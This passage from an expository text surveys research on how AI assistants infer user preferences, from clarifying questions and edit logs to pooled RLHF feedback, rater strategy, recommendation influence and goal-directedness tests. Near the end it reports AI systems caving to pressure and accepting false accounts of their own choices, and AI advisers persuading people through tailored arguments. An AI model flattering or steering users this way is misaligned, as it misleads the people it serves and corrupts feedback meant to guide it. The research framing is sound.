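An assistant can also apply the assistance game during a conversation, without extra training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does this. In its conversational assistance game, the state includes everything the two players have said, and θ is an intent written in ordinary language. The reward is how well the result fits that intent, minus the user's burden of reading and writing messages.

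"Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. For an ambiguous question like this, REVOIR uses a language model to list up to five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation, then turns the scores into probabilities. It drafts five clarifying questions, simulates how a user with each intent would reply, and uses the replies to estimate how good its final answer would be. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement over answering immediately outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

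For example, suppose the probability that the user means the 1947 film is 0.7 and the right answer is worth 1. Naming Gwenn immediately is then worth 0.7. If asking which film the user means lowers the reward by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so REVOIR should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and this also lowers the reward by 0.1, answering immediately is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so REVOIR should answer without asking.

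Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions like this one, with a language model playing the user. REVOIR modeled the user with a different language model and different instructions, so its model of the user was not perfect. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Correctness runs from 0 to 1, and "clarifications" includes both questions and corrections.

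| Method | Correctness, no corrections allowed | Questions | Correctness, corrections allowed | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers immediately | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Reasons in words, then asks or answers | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most, allowing for costs | 0.531 | 3.8 | 0.565 | 5.3 |
| REVOIR | 0.540 | 3.1 | 0.569 | 2.7 |

REVOIR's answers were no better here than those of a model that simply reasoned before asking, but it bothered the user less, especially when corrections were possible. With two larger models, REVOIR's answers were also more accurate than those from simple reasoning. The main results still held when the simulated user deflected a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's user model did not account for.

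When allowed to reason, one model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from four different versions. For this model, answering this way scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Some users would also rather skim a list than answer a question.

The simulated user was stricter than the human annotators who read the conversations. The annotators agreed with it about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. When they preferred one of two answers, the automatic score ranked the same one higher in 41 of 57 cases.

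In the second test, the assistant made breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. These are the results for simulated people whose preferences were not in the training data or the examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
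| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Trained to ask useful questions (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well with two questions as an assistant that asked 22, and the examples of other people's preferences gave it a further advantage. This version of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference, much as AssistanceZero does for each cell of the house. A version that instead compared complete lists satisfied only 33% of preferences without examples.

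REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. In the kitchen, it asked all its questions before starting to cook, so it could not have made a pie crust while waiting to find out which filling Alice wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

### Learning from logs and edits

Other systems start from a record of the user's past actions. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a programming assistant with a second agent that reads a developer's past sessions and keeps a profile of her, including her coding habits and how she likes to communicate. The assistant consults this agent when an instruction is vague.

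The test used 453 real sessions to create 15 developer profiles, and a language model played each developer. The assistant solved 59.7% of the tasks with the profiles and 18.1% without them (the paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%). The old sessions were much more useful when turned into a description of what the developer wanted than when the assistant searched them directly. With one language model, searching them directly lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

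In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. It made 174 suggestions, one of which was to keep code edits minimal. The developers accepted 74% of them unchanged and another 12% with changes. The trial had no control group, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the system made anyone more productive. A developer may also accept a suggestion that looks right but causes trouble later.

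A richer record could show what the user knew as well as what she did. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots and emails into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it might infer from a wedding invitation that she needs to rent a suit. Eighteen people checked statements based on their own email and rated them 76% accurate on average, and 100% accurate when the system was most confident. If Ada reads the forecast on her computer, the record would include it, so the assistant would know what she believed about the rain. But the system would also record much that she might prefer to keep private. It is designed to filter out such information, and users can edit or delete what it infers.

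Screenshots can also be used for imitation. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 hours of phone use from 20 people over a month and trained models to predict what each person would do next. About 17% of the predictions closely matched what the person did, rising to 26% for the most confident ones. In one of their examples, someone has snoozed her alarm three times. The model might correctly predict that she will snooze it again, but that doesn't mean she would want an assistant to do it for her.

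People's edits to an assistant's drafts are a more direct source of evidence about what they want. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from these edits. Designers can train the assistant to write the edited version, or treat each edit as a choice of the new version over the old one. The paper uses simulated users to test how well assistants adapt to an individual, so the results of that test may be misleading.

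Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people and the language model GPT-4o edit summaries for a particular audience while a system tried to learn their style. With GPT-4o as the user, two learning methods reduced the amount of editing after a single summary, then stopped improving. With people, only one of the methods improved over ten summaries, and the eight people who used it mostly deleted sentences. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. The human sample was small, with only 30 of the 76 people recruited remaining after dropouts and exclusions.

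The system's notes were sometimes too vague to use. It correctly noted that a user had shortened a summary a lot but didn't record its new length, so its later summaries were no shorter. Edits may also show only part of what people want, because someone who starts from a finished draft may stop editing once it is acceptable, even if she would have written something quite different herself.

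## Whose preferences a learned model describes

People often work out what others want from their choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) studied how people do this in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a candy called X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Someone who takes a bag with only X in it over a bag of four other candies probably loves X, while someone who takes four candies, including X, over a single other one may just want more candy.

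The researchers compared these rankings with a model that adds up the value of the candies in each bag, applies the Boltzmann rule and uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. On average, the model placed a card 2.3 positions away from where the students put it. Ranking the cards by how surprising each choice was gave an average error of 7.0 positions. Ranking them by how likely an X-lover was to make each choice gave an error of 17.8, because that method ignores other explanations for the choice, such as only one bag being on offer.

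The model did less well when 42 students judged choices between sets of electric shocks. Its best version was off by 4.3 positions, and the students judged in different ways. Eight seemed to consider how bearable the target shock was, and 12 seemed to consider whether it was more bearable than the others. Nine followed simpler rules, and the rest fitted no group. The choosers were imaginary, so the experiments show how people attribute preferences to others but not how often those attributions are right.

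### What the claim assumes

The students could take for granted that one person had made each choice, knew what was in the bags and was under no pressure. An assistant with a record of Ada's decisions can't. If it claims that a fitted model gives Ada's preferences, it assumes that:

- Ada made the decisions;
- one set of preferences lies behind all of them;
- the human model is right about what she knew and how she errs;
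- the fitted model predicts her choices in situations the record doesn't cover;
- nobody else's influence produced the choices.

A model can fit the record perfectly even when one of these assumptions is false. The missing forecasts and the faulty weather app showed how the assumption about knowledge and errors can fail. The record can't confirm that assumption, because any reward function can produce any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

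### One model for many people

Suppose an office buys one kind of tea for everyone. Of the staff, 60% prefer black tea to mint by 1 unit. The other 40% sleep badly after caffeine and prefer mint by 10. Everyone always picks the tea they prefer. An algorithm that pools the choices without names sees black tea win 60% of the time, so with β = 1 it infers a difference in value of

log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

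in favour of black tea. But the average difference in value is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

which favours mint. The fitted model describes someone who slightly prefers black tea and picks mint two times in five by mistake. Nobody in the office is like that.

If the staff made Boltzmann errors, the algorithm would get the order right, because their mistakes would carry information about how much they care, as with Ada's umbrella. People who barely prefer black tea would often pick mint, so the staff would choose black tea only 44% of the time and the fitted model would favour mint by 0.25.

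In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Here, the hidden context is who made each choice. It could also be the day of the week, so the problem can arise even when all the data come from one person. They proved that when there is hidden context, the usual algorithm ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

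This has odd consequences. Suppose the office also asks about camomile, which is nobody's favourite. The black-tea drinkers rank it last, and the mint drinkers rank it second. If people compare each pair equally often, the results are:

| Tea | Wins against black | Wins against mint | Wins against camomile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mint | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
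| Camomile | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Mint now comes first, although nobody's preference between black tea and mint has changed. The black-tea drinkers could make black tea win by pretending to prefer camomile to mint, which would lower mint's average to 40% and raise camomile's to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training on pooled feedback gives people this incentive to misreport their preferences.

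They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone. If the mint drinkers preferred mint by 0.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices. The usual algorithm gets the order right if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild technical condition holds.

To fix this, they give each option a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick the chatbot), and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

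| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, bottom of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution of scores helped only when the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. This penalises answers that do very badly by one of the two standards. It is useful for safety, but the designers don't learn from it which raters wanted what.

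### A model for each person

To find out whose preferences a model describes, designers have to keep track of who made each choice. Few people give enough feedback to train a model of their own, so most methods share information between users. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a small set of reward functions and treats each user as a mixture of them. It also guesses what each user would think of answers that nobody has rated, and trains on the guesses it is most confident about. The table shows how often different models predicted which of two texts a real person preferred.

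| Data | One pooled model | Best earlier per-user method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, users seen in training | 80.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Chatbot answers, new users | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| Summaries, users seen in training | 63.2% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Summaries, new users | 64.3% | 69.8% | 70.1% |

For the chatbot answers, each new user supplied only 12 comparisons, and personalisation added about three percentage points, which is similar to the variation between training runs. It added more for the summaries, where the pooled model was worse.

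As the pooled model's 80% shows, a model could predict four in five of Ada's choices without any information specific to her, because she often likes what most people like. The margin by which a model beats the pooled model at predicting her choices is better evidence that it describes Ada. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can judge answers by an individual's preferences, even the best general-purpose model scored below 76% in every subject area, and larger models were not reliably better.

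PerSPL's guesses also depend on its convention of pushing the average score of every pair of answers towards zero, which makes scores easier to compare between questions. Comparisons show only the difference between two answers to the same question, so scores of 101 and 100 for one pair and 1 and 0 for another predict the same choices as 0.5 and −0.5 for both. With the first set of scores, though, the answer that the user rejected in the first pair looks far better than the one she preferred in the second. Ada may have thought both answers to one question were excellent and both answers to another were terrible, but her comparisons wouldn't show it.

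All these tests use new comparisons of a familiar kind, so they don't show that the model could predict what Ada would want in a different part of her life. Even digital twins built from much richer records did poorly on new questions.

### Competing for the assistant

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to an assistant that serves several people. The assistant maximises some combination of everyone's rewards, such as the sum, while each person cares only about her own, so each has a reason to exaggerate her preferences.

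Suppose Ada likes an office at 20 degrees and her colleague Ben likes it at 24. Each sets the thermostat for a day, and an assistant then keeps the office at the average of the two settings. If Ben honestly chooses 24, Ada should choose 2 × 20 − 24 = 16, which brings the average to 20. If the assistant assumes that Ada chose the temperature she likes, it will wrongly infer that she prefers 16 degrees.

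Fickinger and colleagues used the same formula to find ways to mislead maximum-entropy IRL, replacing temperature with the average features of a route. Two simulated people each demonstrated one route through a small grid, and the algorithm fitted a single reward function to both. The second person did best by taking her favourite route when their preferences overlapped, but did better by taking another route when the first person wanted something quite different.

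They also applied a classic theorem about voting to the case where people care much more about what the assistant will do later than about the demonstration itself. In that case, any rule without randomness that gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do must either limit the outcome to two possibilities or let one person decide.

People have less reason to mislead the assistant when the demonstration matters to them. Ada, for example, has to spend a day at 16 degrees to get her way. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 0.5 to her each turn and her next favourite is worth 0.4. If she picks her favourite less than 90% of the time, she loses on average more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per turn. She can gain at most 0.5 from the assistant's one final choice, so if she has more than 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 turns before it, any such strategy is worse than always picking her favourite.

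Even honest choices may reveal only people's favourites. In the office, they would show that 60% of the staff like black tea best, but not how badly the others sleep after drinking it. An assistant that watches one person who never errs, and then commits to one option, would lose no reward. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with several such people, it can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

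Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar problem in RLHF. They proved that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by faking a strong preference about something that none of the raters cares about. But with k raters, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average reward.

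Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Under some further assumptions, raters then gain little by lying. If three people want 20, 22 and 24 degrees, the first can't lower the median by claiming to want 6. But the median also ignores strong preferences that are real. In the tea example, the median person prefers black tea by 1, so the office would buy black tea.

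### Decisions made in a role

Ada may also make decisions that aren't meant to reflect her own preferences. An assistant that learns from the hotels she books for work might infer her employer's travel budget and apply it when booking her honeymoon.

People paid to rate chatbot answers are in a similar position. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles they might have. They may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, as when the instructions ask which answer best fits company policy. They may provide evidence, for example about whether most people would find an answer offensive. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide what the system should do.

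If Ada applies a policy she dislikes, a model fitted to her ratings describes the policy as she understands it. Her role also affects what to do when raters disagree. The designers can overrule disagreement about company policy as an error, but disagreement about what is offensive may accurately reflect a divided public. Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each quality they rate, instead of processing every rating the same way.

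Even a rater who gives her own opinion may not have a settled one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant, shown an answer that confused Lucifer with a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

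This is good evidence that people's explanations can't confirm what they prefer, but weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, so people may have trusted the page or forgotten the details, and some of their explanations matched the answer they originally picked. Asking the same people to choose again a week later would be a stronger test.

### Choices that someone else influenced

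Recommendations make it harder to tell what someone likes. If Ada watches a film that Netflix put at the top of her screen, she may love that kind of film or may just have picked the first thing she saw. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate these two explanations using the choices of two million Netflix users. Most of the authors worked for the company. Their model is a version of the Boltzmann rule in which a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's value.

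Recommending a title triples an average user's chance of watching it. In a Boltzmann model, tripling a small probability requires a bonus of about log 3 = 1.1, and a model without the bonus would count that 1.1 as part of the user's taste. The researchers also compared people who received a recommendation with average users who didn't. They attributed 51.3% of the difference in viewing to the first group already being more interested in the title. Another 41.9% came from recommendations having more effect on the people Netflix targets, and 6.8% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

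These figures assume that recommendations vary more or less at random once the model accounts for what Netflix knew about the user and the title. An experiment that randomly changed the recommendations supports the model: its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they actually switched. But the model infers each user's taste from what she has already watched, which earlier recommendations also influenced. It can separate the effect of current recommendations from her present taste, but it can't show how she acquired that taste.

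An AI adviser can influence a decision more directly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI recommended a course of action and, for some people, tailored its arguments to their circumstances. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, even with the same recommendation and evidence. People noticed the tailoring and reported being influenced more, but their ratings of the AI showed no detectable change. An assistant would therefore learn little from Ada's ratings about whether it was pushing her.

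Preferences can also shift over a longer period. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after 28 days of five-minute conversations with an AI, people's preference for talking to an AI about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while their preference for talking to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that an AI's opinionated writing suggestions may change what people think as well as what they write, although the study could not establish cause and effect.

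A choice can still reflect Ada's own preferences when someone else has influenced it. If a friend warns her about rain and she takes her umbrella, the friend changed her belief about the weather, but her dislike of getting wet is still her own. The assistant can account for this by recording the warning as part of what she knew. A suggestion she follows only because it comes first on a list is different, since she learns nothing about the option from it. Designers could look for such effects by sometimes leaving out suggestions or randomizing their order, and seeing which of Ada's choices stay the same.

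The worst case is an assistant that chooses for Ada and later treats those choices as hers. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that a generic AI agent's choices for people were much less distinctive than the ones they made themselves. Personalising the agent helped preserve differences between people but narrowed the range of things each person got. A model trained on these choices would describe the agent's guesses about Ada's preferences, and each new round of training could narrow those guesses further. The record should therefore show who made each choice, just as the clone that brought the wrong tea needed to remember that it had made the choice itself.

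### Do AI systems have preferences?

Researchers have also started to fit preference models to AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. The estimated utilities fitted the choices of larger models better, which the researchers took as evidence that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the values were troubling, such as placing more weight on the lives of people from some countries than from others.

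A good fit shows that a language model answers one type of question consistently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines whether the same preferences also predict what models do in other situations. The study tested three language models on 15 choice tasks, such as dividing money with someone, and on three games. In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one token to the two players combined. In the other two, players try to prevent a shared loss or share a resource that could run out.

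The reward function has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and the effect on the environment. A separate set of parameters describes imperfect decisions: how much the model discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how closely it follows its values, whether it tends to repeat itself and how often it acts at random. The researchers estimated both sets together so that they wouldn't automatically mistake poor planning for selfishness.

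All three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the choice tasks but almost none in the games, so anyone who relied on the choice tasks would have described them as generous. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than the choice tasks predicted. But a model of their behaviour in one game did help to predict their choices in the others.

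The researchers also told the models what to care about. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.95 in the choice tasks but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource. A weight of 1 would mean perfect obedience. The same language model can play dozens of characters, so it matters whether a claim about its preferences refers to the model without instructions or to a character it is playing. A character's preferences belong at least partly to whoever wrote the instructions.

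Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove there is only one way to divide a model's behaviour into preferences and errors. They also cite several studies that question whether language models have stable preferences, because their choices can change with the order of the options, the wording of the task or the reasoning settings.

Wu's experiments with 15 language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, add to these doubts. Each model chose between two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but one of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false account 52% of the time when it had given its choice without reasons. Under explicit pressure to change its mind, the typical model gave up its choice in 91% of cases. A fitted utility may therefore describe only how a model answers a particular kind of prompt.

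### Testing for goals

An even more basic assumption is that the system has goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) examines this assumption by comparing two descriptions of a system, as a device that converts inputs into outputs by a rule or as an agent that pursues a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on how well each description predicts its behaviour.

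To see how this works, suppose an object is moving around a grid of 25 squares. As a device, it has a fixed direction for each square, which we don't know in advance, so each move from a new square has a probability of 1/4. As an agent, it takes a shortest route to one of 25 possible goals. If two moves are usually equally good, each has a probability of 1/2. Starting from even odds, after n moves from new squares that all fit the same goal, the odds that it is an agent are

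(1/25) × (1/2)ⁿ / (1/4)ⁿ = 2ⁿ / 25

The odds are about 1.3 to 1 after five moves and 41 to 1 after ten, but they depend on which devices we consider. A ball rolling in a straight line would look like an agent under this comparison unless we included the rule "keep going the same way".

Later researchers have proposed other tests. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Ada would stop carrying her umbrella if it leaked, but a machine that hands out umbrellas whenever the forecast passes 50% would keep handing out leaky ones. An observer has to change something to run this test, so a record of past decisions may not be enough. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues adapt the maximum-entropy method to measure how much better we can predict a system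 by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

None of these tests shows whose goals they are. A perfect assistant would look highly goal-directed, and the goals would be Ada's.

### Finding the user

In an assistance game, the assistant knows from the start which actions are the human's. A real assistant may have to work out which of the many things around it is the person it should help. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to do this called PreDCA. The assistant looks for agents that could have prevented it from running by acting differently, such as the person who switched it on. It then identifies its user among these agents and infers what that user wants.

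Kosoy's rule for this last step gives a reward function U a probability proportional to

2^(−length of U) / (share of random policies that do at least as well by U)

where the length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes U. Suppose Ada makes ten yes-or-no decisions, so she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. If only her actual policy is best by U, the share is 1/1,024 and U gains a factor of 1,024. This makes up for ten extra bits of length. A reward function that just lists her ten choices needs about ten bits to do so, so it gains nothing overall. "Stay dry, but don't carry things for no reason" does better if it explains the same choices in fewer bits.

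The rule also rejects two of the absurd explanations of Ada's umbrella. If she were indifferent to everything, every policy would do equally well, so the share would be 1 and the zero-reward explanation would gain nothing. If she enjoyed getting soaked, nearly every other policy would do better than hers, so that explanation would gain almost nothing either. Kosoy's rule can reject these explanations because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want, a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. The same assumption can also cause errors. If Ada consistently gives too little weight to discomfort that is hours away, the rule may imply that she doesn't much mind the rain.
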